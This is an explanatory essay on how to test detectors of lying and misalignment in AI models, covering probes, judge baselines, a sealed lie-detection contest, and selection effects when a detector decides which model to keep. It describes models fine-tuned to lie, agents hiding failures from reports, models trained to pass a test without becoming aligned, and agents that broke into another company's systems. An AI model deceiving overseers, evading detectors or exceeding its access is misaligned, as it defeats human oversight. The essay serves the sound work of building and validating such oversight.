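A new predictor should do better than the simplest method available. For the company's probe, that might be another language model that reads the agent's report and the record of its work. EleutherAI showed how well a reader can do with almost no evidence. Its researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They then gave every question the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie only for the 60 questions the model had answered correctly.

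Three judge models separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, even though all the replies were identical. Checking whether a small judge model could answer the question itself gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too. A probe that scored 0.80 on these data might therefore be detecting easy questions, and would do no better than a check that doesn't use the model's internals.

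Developers should also hold out whole models and whole kinds of behaviour for testing. Goyal and colleagues told four language models to be honest or to deceive, trained probes on their answers, and then tested the probes on three other kinds of lie without retraining them. With the most data and the fullest access to the models, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the others. For Llama, AUROC fell least, by 0.18, on a game in which the model can also be instructed to lie. When models chose wrong answers under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

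More training data made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, even as it improved their scores on familiar ones. On familiar lies, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by about 0.06 for probes that could read activations. On unfamiliar lies, more data lowered it by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, and the decline began after about 560 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data fitted the probes more closely to one kind of lie, perhaps partly to traces of the instruction to deceive. A developer who tested only on familiar lies would see the score rise and keep adding data.

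More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. On model organisms from Cooney and colleagues, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for their Did-You-Lie probe. The new probe did better on the organisms that deny knowing a user's gender, but its AUROC was about 0.04 lower on the one that makes deliberate mathematical errors. The comparison is uneven because the 0.75 averages results from organisms on two base models, while the 0.94 covers only those on Qwen 3.6 27B. The probes also use different training data and read activations at different points. A fair comparison would run both on the same organisms, with a threshold fixed beforehand.

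### A sealed contest for lie detectors

In a sealed test, outsiders collect the test cases and keep them secret until the developers have submitted their method. Cadenza Labs, the research group behind Liars' Bench, organised one in summer 2026 with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets researchers read the activations of large models remotely. Nine independent teams created datasets of lies, and the organisers ranked detectors by average AUROC across datasets that competitors couldn't see (Cadenza Labs, *Aletheia's Quest*, 2026). In *Red Team* (Cadenza Labs, 2026), their call for dataset makers, the organisers asked for lies that go beyond those in Liars' Bench and told the makers to keep them private until the contest ended. A team could earn $25,000 for delivering what it had agreed to.

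EleutherAI competed in the contest and has written about it. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. Teams could check their progress every half hour on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, which included both ordinary models and models fine-tuned to lie. A standard judge model already averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on Iris but only about 0.56 on Notus.

EleutherAI improved on this judge by having it answer each question before it saw the suspect's reply. The judge then broke the reply into separate claims and checked them against its own knowledge. Adding the suspect model's assessment of its own transcript and limited use of a probe raised the average validation AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. On the last day, another team reached about 0.97.

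Scores were lower on the hidden datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that the top entry averaged 0.868 on the eight of ten that they could use for comparison. Repeated submissions probably explain little of this gap. If each of the six combinations of model and validation dataset had 400 answers, half of them lies, choosing the highest-scoring of 290 equally good detectors would raise the average by only about 0.01. The hidden lies were probably harder to detect. The best entry scored 0.992 on one dataset of models that conceal the user's gender, but only 0.610 on lies from the game Blood on the Clocktower. On that game, 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored 0.625 or higher.

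EleutherAI is not a neutral critic, since it led for most of the month and lost on the last day, but its objections are specific. Most of the lies it saw were factual claims that a judge could check without knowing anything about the model's goals. The organisers' definition of a lie also didn't require an intention to mislead, so it covered a reply that correctly placed Ankara in Turkey, said a deceptive answer would follow, and then placed the city in Luxembourg. An agent on a long task might mislead people by leaving out a failure, without saying anything clearly false, and the contest hardly tested for this. The results also give little support for a universal probe. When EleutherAI later ran five of its linear probes on a wider collection of data, each one rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

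Someone other than the developers should also rerun the code. Cooney and colleagues found the error in the Apollo probe's threshold only because they repeated the work. Al Zami and colleagues report a similar, unresolved problem in the contest. The organisers corrected their starter code on 22 July, but it is unclear whether the official runs on the Qwen organisms loaded the added weights that make those models lie. If they did not, some detectors were reading the activations of a different model from the one that produced the lies.

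Outsiders can check only what a company lets them see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

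### Earthquakes and sepsis

Seismologists have the most experience with testing predictions on future cases. Before a five-year test in California, run by the forerunner of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, teams submitted the number of earthquakes they expected in each small square of a map. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts in California* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) reports 31 earthquakes of the agreed size. One large earthquake in 2010 was linked to 16 of the other 30, so the test provided far fewer than 31 independent cases. The Collaboratory later had modellers hand over their programs, which its testing centres run automatically, so nobody can adjust a forecast as results come in.

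AI forecasters could copy most of this now, including the deadline, the common format and the independent scoring, but their subject is much less stable. California's faults will be much the same in ten years, and forecasts don't affect them. AI companies change their methods every few months, read the forecasts, and often run the benchmarks used to score them. Frequent small earthquakes also provide plenty of data between large ones, whereas nobody knows whether small gains in AI ability follow the same pattern as large jumps.

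An outside test can greatly change the assessment of a predictor already in use, as it did for a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the American hospital-records company that supplied the model, had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level tested, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. Another alert level could have caught more cases, with more false alarms, but could not have raised the AUROC.

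Wong and colleagues needed only the sepsis model's scores and their own hospital's records. A company that uses another developer's lie detector could run a similar check without knowing how the detector works. Establishing the correct labels would be much harder, though. Doctors disagree about the exact definition of sepsis, but a patient's records usually contain enough information to apply one. There is no comparable record of what a language model believed, and researchers have verified what a model believed for only a few models. A deceptive model might also try to avoid detection, whereas patients don't try to hide sepsis.

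### Applying the steps to the two claims

The company can complete almost every step for its probe within weeks or months. The research group can prepare its test just as quickly, but then has to wait for the outcomes it forecast.

| Step | Probe for lies by the company's agent | Early warning of capability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and its scope | Now: false reports of finished work | Now: benchmarks, size of jump, six-month period |
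| Say what counts as failure | Now: catches under half of the lies of any held-out kind | Now: misses any of the next four jumps |
| Count the candidates tried | Now, if the team kept records | Now, if the group kept records |
| Freeze the method and threshold | Now | Now, including which models count |
| Compare with a baseline | Now: a model that reads the record of the work | Now: random warnings in force half the time |
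| Hold out models and behaviours | Now: model organisms from other teams | Partly: other companies and tasks share the same history |
| Run a sealed outside test | Now, if the company gives access | Must wait, because past jumps are public |
| Have outsiders rerun the code | Now | Now |
| Score future cases | Must wait for lies that nobody prompted or trained | Must wait for further jumps |

Testing an early-warning indicator could take years. If jumps come about once a year, the next four will take about four years, and a useless indicator with a 50% chance of catching each jump would still catch all four 6% of the time. A good indicator that catches 90% of jumps would miss at least one of the four, and so fail the test, 34% of the time. If the test covered eight jumps and allowed one miss, the useless indicator would pass only 3.5% of the time and the good one 81%, but the test would take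 about eight years.

The group could get results sooner by predicting jumps on many separate benchmarks, as long as it counted benchmarks that move together as one case. It should also publish every warning as it is issued, including those that turn out to be false alarms. Until enough jumps have happened, it can claim only that its indicator fits past data and that anyone can check its future warnings.

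Testing the probe on a sealed set of model organisms can show the company within months that it fails. Success would apply only to lies like those in the set, and even with a perfect record on a few organisms, the probe could still have a high miss rate. The company can't control how soon real lies by the agent will turn up, and someone will have to establish that each was a lie and not a mistake. The company should also have people review a random sample of the reports the probe doesn't flag, so that it doesn't count only the lies the probe catches.

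### How use changes a predictor

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A doctor who responds to a sepsis alert may prevent the illness, which makes the alert look like a false alarm. In the March 2025 LessWrong post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott considers what happens when a developer uses a misalignment detector to decide which model to keep.

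In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training aligned AI, and 90% of them produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and nine of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and nine of them also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, the final model has the same 50% chance, five times the original rate. Passing a second, equally accurate test with independent errors would raise it to 90%. But if the developer trains a model against the test, the model may learn to pass without becoming aligned, and passing would then no longer be evidence of alignment.

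MacDermott accepts that selection helps little when aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, argues that developers have many imperfect measures of alignment and that some are better kept in reserve.

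A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, and it will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. The probability that a passing model is aligned depends on how many models failed before it. It is 50% if the first model passes, 10% after one failure, and about 1% after two. A developer who reports that the released model passed should therefore also report the number of earlier failures.

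### When strict testing is too slow

One objection is that AI models change too quickly for such thorough testing. The lie-detection contest took more than five months from its call for datasets to its awards event, and Anthropic released several new models in that time. A probe's weights are specific to one model, and the company may have replaced that model by the time a thorough test ends. If developers had to finish every step before using a detector, they would often have none to use, and an imperfect detector may be better than nothing.

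Developers can shorten the wait by keeping sealed datasets ready and testing the procedure for building the probe, which they can refit to each new model. Some wait remains because a new model may lie in new ways. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* records a more general reply, that the required rigour depends on the context. Participants thought a company's safety claims about a model it has released should meet a higher standard than a paper exploring a new technique. They also declined to require every paper to test whether a detector still works after a model is trained against it, which they saw as a separate research question.

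The same detector can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose releasing a dangerously misaligned model would be 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance of dangerous misalignment exceeds about 2%. Suppose also that a mediocre detector flags 60% of misaligned models and 20% of aligned ones. If the developer's initial estimate is 1%, a flag raises it to about 3%, which is enough to justify a delay. But if the initial estimate is 5%, a pass lowers it only to 2.6%, which is still too high to justify a release.

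These figures depend on the developer knowing the detector's error rates, which the tests are supposed to establish. If a developer uses a poorly tested probe to choose which transcripts people read first, its mistakes do little harm, provided people also read some transcripts it did not flag. Before a developer uses the probe as a reason to release a model, people who don't benefit from the release should run a sealed test of it on held-out kinds of deception.
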